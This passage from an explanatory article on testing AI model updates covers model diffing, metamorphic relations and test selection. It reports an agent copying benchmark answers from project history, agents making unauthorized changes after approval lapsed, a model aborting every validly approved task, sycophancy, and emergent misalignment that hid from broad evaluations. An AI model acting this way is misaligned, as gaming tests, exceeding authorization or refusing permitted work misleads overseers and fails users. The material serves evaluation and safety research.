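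The test somewhat favors comparison, because nobody can tell that answers are 10 percent longer without seeing the originals. When the planted behavior was blatant, agents that saw only one model often found it too. The test is still fair for a company looking for regressions, since a regression is by definition a change from the baseline. But a company that wants to know whether the candidate is safe also needs to examine it alone, because a comparison won't reveal faults that both versions share.

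The analogy with code is also limited because a small amount of training can change many behaviors at once, whereas a small code change produces a short diff. Google DeepMind tried its agents on the Gemma model with the hidden assumption about gender, and the agents missed it as well. But they found that the retrained model gave shorter, plainer answers and no longer mentioned that it was an AI when users raised safety-critical matters. A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that the training examples were written in that plain style. These changes were side effects of the training, which a company most needs to know about when it checks an update.

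### When trivial findings hide serious ones

A list of 50 true differences can be of little use if most of them don't matter. When Google DeepMind had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting differences between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it chose the use of emojis and the preferred method for computing Fibonacci numbers along with the suicide helplines.

The interest ratings in Kempf and colleagues' results are more worrying. Harmful advice scored 2.67, less than invented facts, so a company that read only the findings rated 3 or higher would have missed it. A second method in the same study turned up much the same behavior, described as counterintuitive, potentially harmful advice presented with too much confidence, and that description scored 4.33. The rating apparently depended heavily on the wording, which makes it a poor way to decide which findings people should read.

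*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) likewise reports that earlier methods of comparing a retrained model with its original fail to isolate the unusual behavior that auditors look for. It proposes two new methods and tests them on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 planted behaviors. One method, which compares the original and retrained models' weights, worked well on models trained on synthetic documents but barely helped on those trained on example conversations.

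For agents, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) had more success by letting people judge. The tool summarizes each action an agent takes, maps similar actions close together and highlights those that one model takes more often than other models do. On the programming benchmark Commit0, it highlighted how often MiniMax-M2.5 looked through a project's history. The history still contained the code that agents were supposed to write, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

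A grader might not have caught this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it said the action was routine until they gave it a report describing the exploit. Across three benchmarks, a reviewer following Hodoscope's order would have reached the first confirmed case of cheating after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. Hodoscope depends on one model cheating more than the others.

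### Rare behaviors

Behavioral model diffing can describe only what appears in the answers it collects. If one message in 1,000 reports an emergency, a sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about one, which is too few to form a group. Agents can target their prompts at specific behaviors, but they collect fewer answers. If each turn covers one prompt, 50 runs produce at most 2,500 answers from each model. Among 2,500 answers, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 would have about a 22 percent chance of appearing at least once.

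A company with access to its own models can make rare behaviors more common. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate word a score. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the effect of an update on these scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

A larger α exaggerates the update's effect more, but too large a value makes the text incoherent. Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when α was set to 0.3. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers but only about 90 amplified ones. The method can't show how common a behavior is in normal use,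 so the tester still has to measure that with the ordinary model.

An update may change the scores a model gives to possible next words without changing its answers. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary web text through a model before and after training and recorded which words' scores rose the most. After training on false facts about baking, words such as "cake" scored higher even in unrelated text. On models with many planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases. It produces a list of words, so somebody still has to work out what the model now does differently and when.

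### What a clean result shows

These tools may miss side effects of training if the prompts don't bring them out. Pope and colleagues tested their pipeline on a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On personality prompts, it confirmed none of its 135 hypotheses. On prompts that asked the model to continue text about particular people and groups, it confirmed an average of 10 out of 50, because the retrained model left answers incomplete or got facts wrong more often than the original.

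Comparing a model with itself measures a tool's false findings but not the changes it misses. To estimate how many it misses, a company could plant changes like the ones it fears, such as a hidden instruction for the model to begin its reply with a question whenever a message mentions poison, and count how many the tool finds. Even if the tool found all ten planted changes in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The estimate would also apply only to changes that resemble the planted ones, and somebody has to think of those in advance.

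## Metamorphic relations: checking how answers should change together

Google DeepMind's agents were better at detecting changes in a model's behavior than at finding what triggered them. A tester who already suspects a trigger can check it by altering one part of a request and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. For example, if staff at the company with the clarifying-question assistant suspected that short messages cause trouble, they could take a long message from a parent whose toddler has drunk bleach, cut it to one line, and check that the answer still includes advice to call poison control.

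A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs should be related when a tester alters an input in a known way. The original is called the source input, and the altered version is called the follow-up input. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either one.

### How a relation exposes a fault

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new tests from ones that had passed, because testers usually learned nothing more from a test once it had passed. In one example, a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. A search for 25 correctly returns the sixth position, so searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, should return the fifth and seventh. But the program skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list, so it reports that neither number is there.

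They also considered a program that finds the shortest route between two places. On a large map, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, at least one is wrong.

The standard example is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin x. Suppose a tester enters 1 as the source input and π − 1, or about 2.14, as the follow-up input. If the program returns 0.8415 and 0.8391, the tester can tell that it has a fault without knowing the sine of 1. The relation doesn't show which output is wrong.

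Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication. For a program f and two inputs,

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs satisfy Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ. In the sine example, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The test fails when the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs do not satisfy Rₒ.

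A program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. The table shows how four faulty sine programs would do on three relations that the real sine function satisfies.

| Program returns | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin(−x) = −sin x | sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − x³/6 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| sin x + 0.1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 2 sin x | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| −sin x | Passes | Passes | Passes |

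Each added relation catches more faults, but metamorphic relations detect only inconsistency between answers. A program that always gets the sign wrong passes all three relations, and a language model that gives the same wrong dose of a medicine however the question is worded will pass any test based on rewording.

### Invariance, direction and reversal

As in differential testing, testers usually compare one feature of each answer, such as whether the model refused. If g is that feature for the source input and g′ is the same feature for the follow-up input, most relations take one of three forms:

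- Invariance: g′ = g. The alteration should make no difference.
- Direction: g′ ≥ g. The alteration should move the answer one way or leave it alone.
- Reversal: g′ ≠ g. The alteration should change the answer, often to its opposite.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical invariance relation, in which replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change whether a program labels a sentence positive, neutral or negative. A direction relation might require advice about chest pain to stay at least as urgent when the user adds that the pain is spreading down one arm. A tester can check a reversal by swapping the names in a question about a parent and child. If the model said Ann is Ben's parent, it should now say Ben is Ann's child.

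A test suite needs more than one form of metamorphic relation. A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance relation but fails every reversal, while one that answers at random passes some reversals by luck but fails many invariance relations.

### Four relations for a frontier model

The table gives four relations that a company could use to test a frontier model, with an invented example of each.

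| Source input | Follow-up input | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I read my wife's texts without her knowing?" | "What's a way to see my wife's messages in secret?" | The model refuses both or neither |
| "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" | The same question, plus "I'm sure you can." | The verdict stays the same |
| "Move my 3 p.m. meeting with Dana to 4." | The same request, plus "Lunch was great today." | The agent uses the same tool |
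| "Publish version 2. Priya has approved it." (The rules require Priya's approval.) | The same request without the approval | The agent publishes only in the first case |

The first three are invariance relations and the last is a reversal. Each has exceptions, and a tester who overlooks them will report faults that don't exist.

**Rewording a request should not change whether the model refuses it, provided the apparent purpose stays the same.** "How do I get into a locked car?" and "How do I break into a locked car?" mean nearly the same thing, but "break into" suggests theft, so a model could reasonably answer the first and refuse the second. A person should therefore check the rewordings. A model that refuses everything also passes, so the tester needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A refusal that disappears when a harmful request is reworded is usually worse than one that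 appears when a harmless request is reworded, so it makes sense to count the two separately.

**Stating the user's opinion should not change a factual verdict.** The tester should add only an opinion without evidence, such as "I think the museum is closed today." If the user also writes "I'm standing outside and the sign says so," the model should take that into account. A stronger version uses two follow-up inputs, one in which the user is sure the claim is true and one in which the user is sure it's false. A model that agrees with both users has failed, whether or not the claim is true. This relation tests for one form of the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025.

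**Adding irrelevant text should not change an agent's choice of tool.** However, a remark that seems like small talk, such as "My calendar app has been down since lunch", could be a good reason to email Dana instead of using the calendar. An agent may also have two tools that do the same job, so a different choice isn't always a mistake. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing results. In a flight-booking task, for example, the test checks that the right passenger has a confirmed seat, however the agent booked it.

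Gupta gave 20 tasks to agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents succeeded in 96.9 percent of runs with the original requests and 88.1 percent when the requests were reworded and contained irrelevant text and corrections. The test combined these changes, so it doesn't show how much of the drop the irrelevant text caused. A test that compares only results would also pass an agent that read a private file while booking the right flight, so a company should also check whether the agent used any tool it had no reason to use.

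*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) scores the choice of tool separately from the details the agent enters into it, so a tester can see whether distracting text made the agent choose the wrong tool or enter the wrong date in the right one. In 15,456 test cases with seven models, confusing or incomplete tool results hurt performance more than altered requests did. A company that tests its agent by adding irrelevant text only to users' messages could therefore miss the larger weakness. *AgentAssay* (2026) suggests changing the list of tools. Reordering the list should make no difference, but removing a tool may force the agent to do something else.

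**Removing a stated authorization should stop an action.** This relation has the best recent evidence. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave agents 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an edit to a support ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions stopped holding. The agent received notice of this in one version of each task but not in the other. Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which the agent had behaved identically up to that point.

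In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro showed each model a record of whether an approval was still valid and asked it to go ahead or abort. The model could not check again.

| Model | Matched pairs | Unauthorized changes without notice | Unauthorized changes with notice | Went ahead, approval invalid | Went ahead, approval valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 17 | 0 | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
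| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 15 | 0 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | 29 | 0 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

(Fable's totals are smaller in the separate test because Anthropic's service refused some of the runs.)

The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the relation in the matched pairs, usually making the change when they had no notice and never when they had one. The separate test shows why a tester has to look at both halves of a reversal. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead on only 2 percent of the invalid approvals, but it also aborted all 54 tasks with valid ones. Its reason was that somebody should check the approval again, which the test didn't allow. Because the model stopped on nearly every task, its low rate on invalid approvals isn't evidence that removing the authorization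 made a difference.

Sometimes an action should continue after an approval is withdrawn, for example if a second person has also approved it. An agent may also be right to do something else instead. In coding tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 could see that they had lost approval to publish to the live site, they published to a test site in all 12 runs. The test site had its own approval, and the instructions named it as the alternative. The tester should therefore check whether the agent took the unauthorized action, not whether it stopped working.

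In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of agent tasks that differ only in the fact that decides whether an action is allowed. They found that four open models still took the forbidden action in 2 to 13 percent of runs after reading that fact.

### What 560,000 tests found

In the largest study of metamorphic relations for language models, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 kinds of language task, from translation to detecting fake news. They implemented 36 of these in LLMORPH, an open-source tool described in a separate paper, *LLMORPH* (Cho and Ruberto, 2026). The tool uses ordinary code to make simple alterations, such as typing errors, and a language model to make harder ones, such as paraphrases.

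Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tests covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things. On average, the models violated a relation in 18 percent of tests. GPT-4 did so in 14 percent, Llama in 18 percent and Hermes in 21 percent.

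In one violation, GPT-4 was asked whether a description of a man playing music implied that he was performing. It correctly answered that the description left this open, since he could have been playing at home. When given a paraphrase, it answered that he was performing.

The violation rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 percent. The models did worst when the researchers swapped two people or things with an unequal relationship, such as a parent and child. A relation that the baseline never violates is still worth keeping when comparing versions, because any violation by the candidate is new.

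These rates are weak evidence about current models, because OpenAI released this version of GPT-4 in November 2023 and Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The catalog of relations and the evidence about what such tests miss will probably remain useful for longer.

The researchers used datasets with answer keys, so they could check how often a relation held even though the answer to the source input was wrong.

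| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer correct | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

About 37 percent of the source answers were wrong, and the relation still held for nearly three quarters of them (27 out of 37). In those cases, the model was usually wrong about the follow-up input too, like the sine program with the wrong sign. But the relations also flagged about 17 percent of the tests in which the source answer was correct (11 out of 64). An answer key for the source inputs would have missed whatever went wrong in those tests.

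### Why more than a third of the alarms were false

Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of the violations and judged about 62 percent of them to be real faults. They picked three from each combination of model, task and relation, so relations with few violations counted as much as those with many. The share of real faults among all the violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62 percent.

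The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one relation adds a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but the tool turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" is harmless in a question about the tallest building, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may make the text more positive, so a higher rating isn't a fault.

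Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMORPH used a small model to score how similar two answers were in meaning, and treated scores above 0.8 as equivalent. "Unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning sometimes scored too low to count as equivalent, which caused 31 percent of the false alarms in question answering. Some questions also have several right answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer before a rewording and the other afterward has made no mistake. When the tested model had to choose one of three fixed labels, the comparison caused no false alarms.

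In *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), Terragni recommends that companies start with five to ten relations suited to their own product, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watch whether the failure rate rises. Tracking the change in failure rate makes false alarms less of a problem, because a badly altered question is equally bad for both versions. However, comparing outputs can still cause more false alarms for one version than the other, just as a grader can make more errors on one version.

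### Telling a violation from chance

Language models also violate relations by chance. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request in 80 percent of runs, however the user words it. If a tester runs two wordings once each, the results will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent, and the tester will record a violation even though rewording has no effect. The tester can measure this chance disagreement by running the source input twice, as in a baseline-against-itself comparison.

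Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Including the original run, 28 percent failed all ten times and 62 percent failed at least six times. The researchers conclude that randomness isn't a major concern. That is reasonable for an average over thousands of tests, but 38 percent of the tests failed in no more than half of their runs, so a single violation is weak evidence about any particular prompt.

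For this reason, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) included an unchanged copy of each problem among the eight alterations in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*. They gave 19 science and math problems to seven open models and measured how much each alteration changed the quality of the solution. Their figures give mixed support to their conclusion that larger models are more fragile. Qwen3-30B, the most stable model, kept its score nearly constant in 79.6 percent of cases, compared with 69.7 percent for the larger Qwen3-235B. But Hermes-4-405B was stable in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 50.7 percent for the smaller Hermes-4-70B, and the larger of two gpt-oss models was also far more stable than the smaller one by this measure.

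The study ran each problem only once per alteration, so it can't separate chance from real effects for individual problems. It also scored solutions by how closely their text matched a reference solution, so a solution with one wrong number can still score well. Although the title refers to agents, the models only solved written problems and used no tools. Terragni lists metamorphic relations for agents among the remaining research tasks.

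### Comparing two versions

Comparing two versions' failure rates can be misleading. Suppose the baseline is a spam filter that labels every message as spam. It passes every invariance relation because its answer never changes. A candidate that bases its labels on the messages' content will fail some of these relations, so an improvement would look like a regression.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, describe a tool that compares versions more carefully. It works in four steps:

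1. The tool applies fixed rules to labeled examples, discards alterations that fail automatic checks and saves the remaining pairs for use with every later version.
2. Both versions label every source and follow-up input.
3. The tool keeps only the pairs whose source input both versions labeled correctly.
4. For each relation, it compares the share of these pairs in which each version satisfied the relation.

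If M is the set of pairs that the tool keeps, the result for each relation is

Δ = (pairs in M that the candidate passes − pairs in M that the baseline passes) / |M|

In the main case, Hossain and colleagues retrained a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. They then added extra spaces to the text, which shouldn't change the answer.

| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
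| Accuracy on the original text | 46.5% | 72.6% |
| Relation satisfied, on 7,513 matched pairs | 69.1% | 44.7% |

The candidate was much more accurate but satisfied the relation on about 1,800 fewer pairs. A company that measured only accuracy would have released it without knowing that extra spaces changed its answers more than half the time, even on questions it could answer correctly.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The task has three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and the baseline did only somewhat better. A weak model may be stable because its answers depend little on the text. Matching doesn't fully remove this advantage, because the filter that calls everything spam labels real spam correctly and keeps that label however the message is changed. Matching also leaves out every question that only the candidate answered correctly,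 so the result doesn't show how stable those new correct answers are.

Alteron assigns each relation a level. If the pass rate on a "hard-fail" relation falls by more than a set threshold, the tool blocks the release. For a "soft-warning" relation, it reports the drop but lets the release continue. The company chooses the levels and the threshold. It can run a quick check on a few examples during development and test the full set before release.

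Hossain and colleagues tested ten relations on four versions of a model, linked by three updates: retraining, training a smaller model to imitate the larger one, and storing the weights with fewer bits. Alteron flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 of them would have blocked a release. All 16 involved spaces, capital letters or typing errors. Switching to the smaller model caused the most regressions, and storing the weights with fewer bits caused only one.

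The threshold matters greatly. On the relations designed for judging how positive a text is, the pass rate fell by as much as 4.8 points without being flagged. A threshold that allows this might be acceptable for a rule about exclamation marks, but it would be far too lenient for one about emergencies.

### Adapting the comparison to open-ended answers

Alteron's tests used BERT-type classifiers, which are much smaller than frontier models and choose from a short list of labels. A frontier model writes free text, so the tester has to compare a chosen feature of the answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) takes this approach. It proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, prompts or reference documents change, to find problems such as weakened refusals without requiring identical text.

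The matching step also has to change, because Alteron needs a correct label for each source input and many questions to a frontier model have no answer key. For the relations about refusals and authorization, the tester only needs to know what the model should do with the source input, such as refuse or publish. The matched pairs are then those in which both versions did what they should with the source input.

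A grader usually has to read the answers, and each test has two answers it could misjudge. If the grader misjudges 2 percent of answers at random, it will report a violation in about 3.9 percent of pairs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) even when the model never violates the relation.

Randomness adds a problem that Alteron's classifiers don't have. If each version gets a prompt right half the time, there is a one-in-four chance that both will get it right on a single run and the prompt will be included. Each version will still fail on it half the time in later runs. The tester should use one set of runs to choose the matched pairs and new runs to compare them. Reusing the first set would make some answers look better than the model's usual behavior.

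The company with the clarifying-question assistant could use this method to test its suspicion about short messages. Suppose its staff collect detailed messages about poisonings and shorten each to ten words or fewer. A clinician confirms that the assistant should still advise calling poison control immediately. Both versions of the model reliably give that advice for 280 of the detailed messages, and the staff then test both on the shortened ones.

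| | Calls for immediate help, detailed message | Calls for immediate help, shortened message |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 280 of 280 | 273 of 280 |
| Candidate | 280 of 280 | 154 of 280 |

The pass rate falls from 97.5 to 55 percent. If the candidate fails on 121 messages that the baseline passes and passes on 2 that the baseline fails, McNemar's statistic is 119²/123, or about 115, so chance can't explain the drop. The company's original suite of 400 tests had shown a net gain of 8.

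The staff might then retrain the candidate to recommend poison control more often. A model that recommended it to everyone would pass the shortening test, so they would also need a test in which the recommendation should disappear, such as replacing "bleach" with "apple juice."

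## Regression test selection: which evaluations a change could affect

The company with the clarifying-question assistant started with 400 tests. It has since added shortened poisoning messages and harmless messages about apple juice, and it will add more tests as staff discover new problems. Running every test after each small adjustment takes time and money. Regression test selection means choosing the existing tests that a particular change could affect. In ordinary software, this can cut the work by two thirds with little loss. It is riskier for a language model, because training can change answers that seem unrelated to it.

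### Safe selection

A selection method is safe if, under stated conditions, it never leaves out a test that would reveal a fault in the changed program. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, worked out the conditions. Let P be the old program, P′ the new one and T the test suite. Their argument has two steps:

1. A test can reveal a fault in P′ only if P and P′ give different outputs on it. This holds if P passed every test in T and the tester has removed any test whose expected result is out of date.
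2. The outputs can differ only if the test runs code that the programmer added, changed or deleted. This holds if everything else that could affect the output stays the same, including the machine and its settings.

Under these conditions, a tester who selects every test that runs changed code will miss no fault that the remaining tests could have revealed.

Rothermel and Harrold published a method based on this reasoning in 1997. *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques*, by Graves, Harrold and colleagues, describes a tool called DejaVu that uses the method. DejaVu records which statements each test runs in the old program and compares the code of the two versions. It then selects every test that ran a deleted statement or will run a new or changed one. DejaVu discarded an average of 45 percent of the tests for programs of 100 to 500 lines, and 95 percent for a system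 of 50,000 lines.

A similar tool did much worse on KornShell, a program that runs typed commands. For 80 percent of the 31 versions, it had to keep every test. The suite had only 16 tests, and many of them used every part of the program.

Safe selection also can't make up for a weak suite. If no test mentions a poisoning, no selection from the suite will include one.

### A dependency graph worked by hand

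A coarser method tracks files instead of statements. It selects every test that depends on a changed file, directly or through other files. Suppose the online shop's software has three source files (tax rules, rounding and photo resizing), two libraries and five tests.

| Library or test | Directly uses |
|---|---|
| Invoice library | Tax rules, rounding |
| Listing library | Rounding, photo resizing |
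| Checkout, refund and accounts tests | Invoice library |
| Product page test | Listing library |
| Photo upload test | Photo resizing |

If a programmer changes the tax rules, the effects can reach the invoice library and, through it, the checkout, refund and accounts tests. The programmer can skip the other two tests. Both libraries use the rounding file, so the method selects four of the five tests when that file changes. If the programmer changed only how the shop rounds yen, and the product page test uses only dollars, the change can't make that test fail, but the method still selects it.

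### How Facebook predicted which tests would fail

Facebook had this problem on a large scale because its apps share a small set of low-level libraries. *Predictive test selection*, a post on Facebook's engineering blog, explains that selecting tests by dependencies meant running as many as a quarter of all available tests for an average change to the mobile code. Programmers submitted tens of thousands of changes a week, each of which could affect about 10,000 tests. Almost 99.9 percent of the selected tests passed.

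Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Test Selection*, describe a system that estimates how likely each dependent test is to fail. It uses these features of the change and the test:

- the types of the changed files, and how often programmers had changed them in the past 3, 14 and 56 days
- how often the test had failed in the past 7, 14, 28 and 56 days
- the test's project, and how many individual checks it contains
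- the shortest distance between a changed file and the test in the dependency graph

The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of checks to the features, and training adds trees that correct the errors of earlier ones. Facebook trained the model on three months of test results and retrained it every week. The model gives each test a score between 0 and 1. Facebook ran every test that scored above a threshold, plus a fixed number of the highest-scoring tests.

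Machalica and colleagues judged the system by three measures:

test recall = failing tests selected / all failing tests

change recall = faulty changes with at least one failing test selected / all faulty changes

selection rate = tests selected / tests that depend on the changed files

Suppose one change breaks eight tests and the system selects seven of them, while another breaks two and the system selects one. Test recall is 80 percent (8 of 10), but change recall is 100 percent because the system selected at least one broken test for each change. If 1,000 tests depend on each change and the system runs 300 of them, the selection rate is 30 percent.

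At Facebook, the system ran fewer than 33 percent of the tests that depended on the changed code, but caught over 95 percent of individual test failures (test recall) and over 99.9 percent of faulty changes (change recall). This halved the cost of testing changes. To find out what the system missed, Facebook ran all the dependent tests on nearly a quarter of the changes, using spare computers at quiet times.

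High change recall is easier to achieve than it looks, because a selection needs to catch only one failure per faulty change. Running just the two highest-scoring tests exposed 70 percent of faulty changes. One failure was enough at Facebook because it blocked the change until a programmer fixed it. Change recall is much less useful for a model update. The invented company's candidate failed 12 tests that the baseline passed, and a selection that included any one of them would count as a success, even if it left out the most dangerous failure.

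Facebook could also tolerate some missed failures because it ran all its tests on the latest version of the code every few hours and built release candidates only from versions that passed. A missed failure usually meant that a programmer learned of the fault a few hours late, before it reached users.

### Later results in software

Aichmann (2025), in *Predictive Test Selection*, tried to reproduce Facebook's result with about 1.3 million test outcomes from 12 open-source Java projects. On held-out data, the model caught about 92 percent of failures, and about 96 percent of the tests it flagged did fail. With suitable thresholds, it beat STARTS, which selects tests by analyzing dependencies, and kept about half of the dependent tests.

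Aichmann considered the scores suspiciously high. The most useful feature was the project's name, which wouldn't help with a new project. The data also contained no flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. The study therefore supports Facebook's approach for stable tests, but tests of language models are rarely stable.

*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes how T-Technologies, the company behind Russia's T-Bank, ranks a mobile app's interface tests by their predicted chance of failure. Running the top 15 percent caught 95 percent of failures and took 36 minutes instead of 202. For everyday use, the company chose to run at most 50 tests per change, or 0.8 percent of the suite, which took about 7 minutes but caught only 26 percent of failures. The company can accept this because it still runs the full suite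 every night.

### Whether the argument applies to models

An AI company might reason that if Facebook could skip two thirds of its tests, it could skip most of its evaluations after a small update. The argument needs five premises:

1. A tester can trace which tests depend on the part that changed.
2. The old version's results are a reliable standard, and repeated runs agree.
3. A narrow change has narrow effects.
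4. Enough past changes exist to show which tests a new one is likely to break.
5. A full run will catch any missed failures before they reach users.

Tracing works for some updates outside the weights. For example, OpenAI's advice about the GPT-6 image-encoding bug sensibly limited reruns of evaluations to developers who work with images, because text-only requests never use the image-encoding code. But retraining changes the weights, and every answer depends on them, so a safe method would select every test, as it did for most versions of KornShell.

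The old version is also a weaker standard to compare against. The invented company's old version failed 60 of its 400 tests, so it doesn't meet Rothermel and Harrold's condition that the old program passed them all. The retraining also changed what counts as a correct answer to a vague request, and nobody has identified every test whose expected result is now out of date.

Repeated runs of a model often give different results, and Facebook's method for handling flaky tests would hide real regressions. Facebook reran each failing test up to ten times and counted a failure only if the test never passed. Suppose the candidate wrongly responds to the bleach message with a question in 90 percent of runs. The chance that it does so ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so Facebook's rule would dismiss this failure as flakiness about two times in three.

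If a company runs the full set of evaluations before release, selection is a reasonable way to save time on the many experimental versions that never reach users. It becomes dangerous when the company skips the full run because an update looks small. Skipping it makes sense only if narrow changes have narrow effects.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the best-known evidence against that premise in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In work first released in February 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers each contained a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original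 model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, so a company that tried its training data on a small model first might have seen nothing wrong. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unsafe advice about extreme sports.

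Whether training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned depends partly on the requests paired with the code. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned. A tool that selected tests by examining only the code would have treated the two datasets alike.

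*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studies a likely mechanism in four open models. Training on misaligned data strengthened internal patterns related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening a single pattern made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting these patterns in misaligned models brought the rate close to normal. Such a pattern is like the shop's rounding file because answers about both code and medicine can depend on it.

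These experiments used extreme data. A company wouldn't knowingly train an assistant on thousands of insecure programs, and a later study that Betley and colleagues cite found the effect only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. But ordinary-looking data can also have side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that Anthropic traced increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset meant to teach business skills. The problem became known only after the model's release.

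Broad tests can also miss the damage. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterward, hid the misalignment from general evaluations. The models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the training data. Betley and colleagues similarly found that the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed normal, gave more misaligned answers when asked to format their replies as Python code. A company should therefore put some unrelated questions into the format of its new training data. The clarifying-question company, for example, could write poisoning messages in the style of its restaurant bookings.

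### Predicting side effects from the training data

If a company could predict a dataset's side effects, it could choose tests for those effects instead of for the dataset's topic. One approach uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil. If v is a vector of length 1 for a trait, and a and a′ are the average activity before and after training, the shift toward the trait is

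shift = (a′ − a) · v

A positive shift means the model's activity has moved toward the trait. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that this shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait the trained model showed. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Data written in an evil character's voice caused a larger shift, and more evil behavior, than data containing incorrect advice.

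Calculating this shift requires the trained model, so a company can't use it to catch bad data before training. To warn companies earlier, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed measuring how far the training data points along each vector. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with a second method that estimates how much each training example contributes to a trait. A company that found a large shift toward flattery could run more flattery tests, even if the data was about cooking. But the company needs a vector for every trait it cares about, and a vector for "asks questions" wouldn't show that the habit is dangerous in an emergency.

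Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, avoid the need to name a trait when analyzing the data. They run the training examples through the untrained model and average its internal activity to get a vector h. They then ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of that vector to its activity:

adjusted activity = normal activity + α × h

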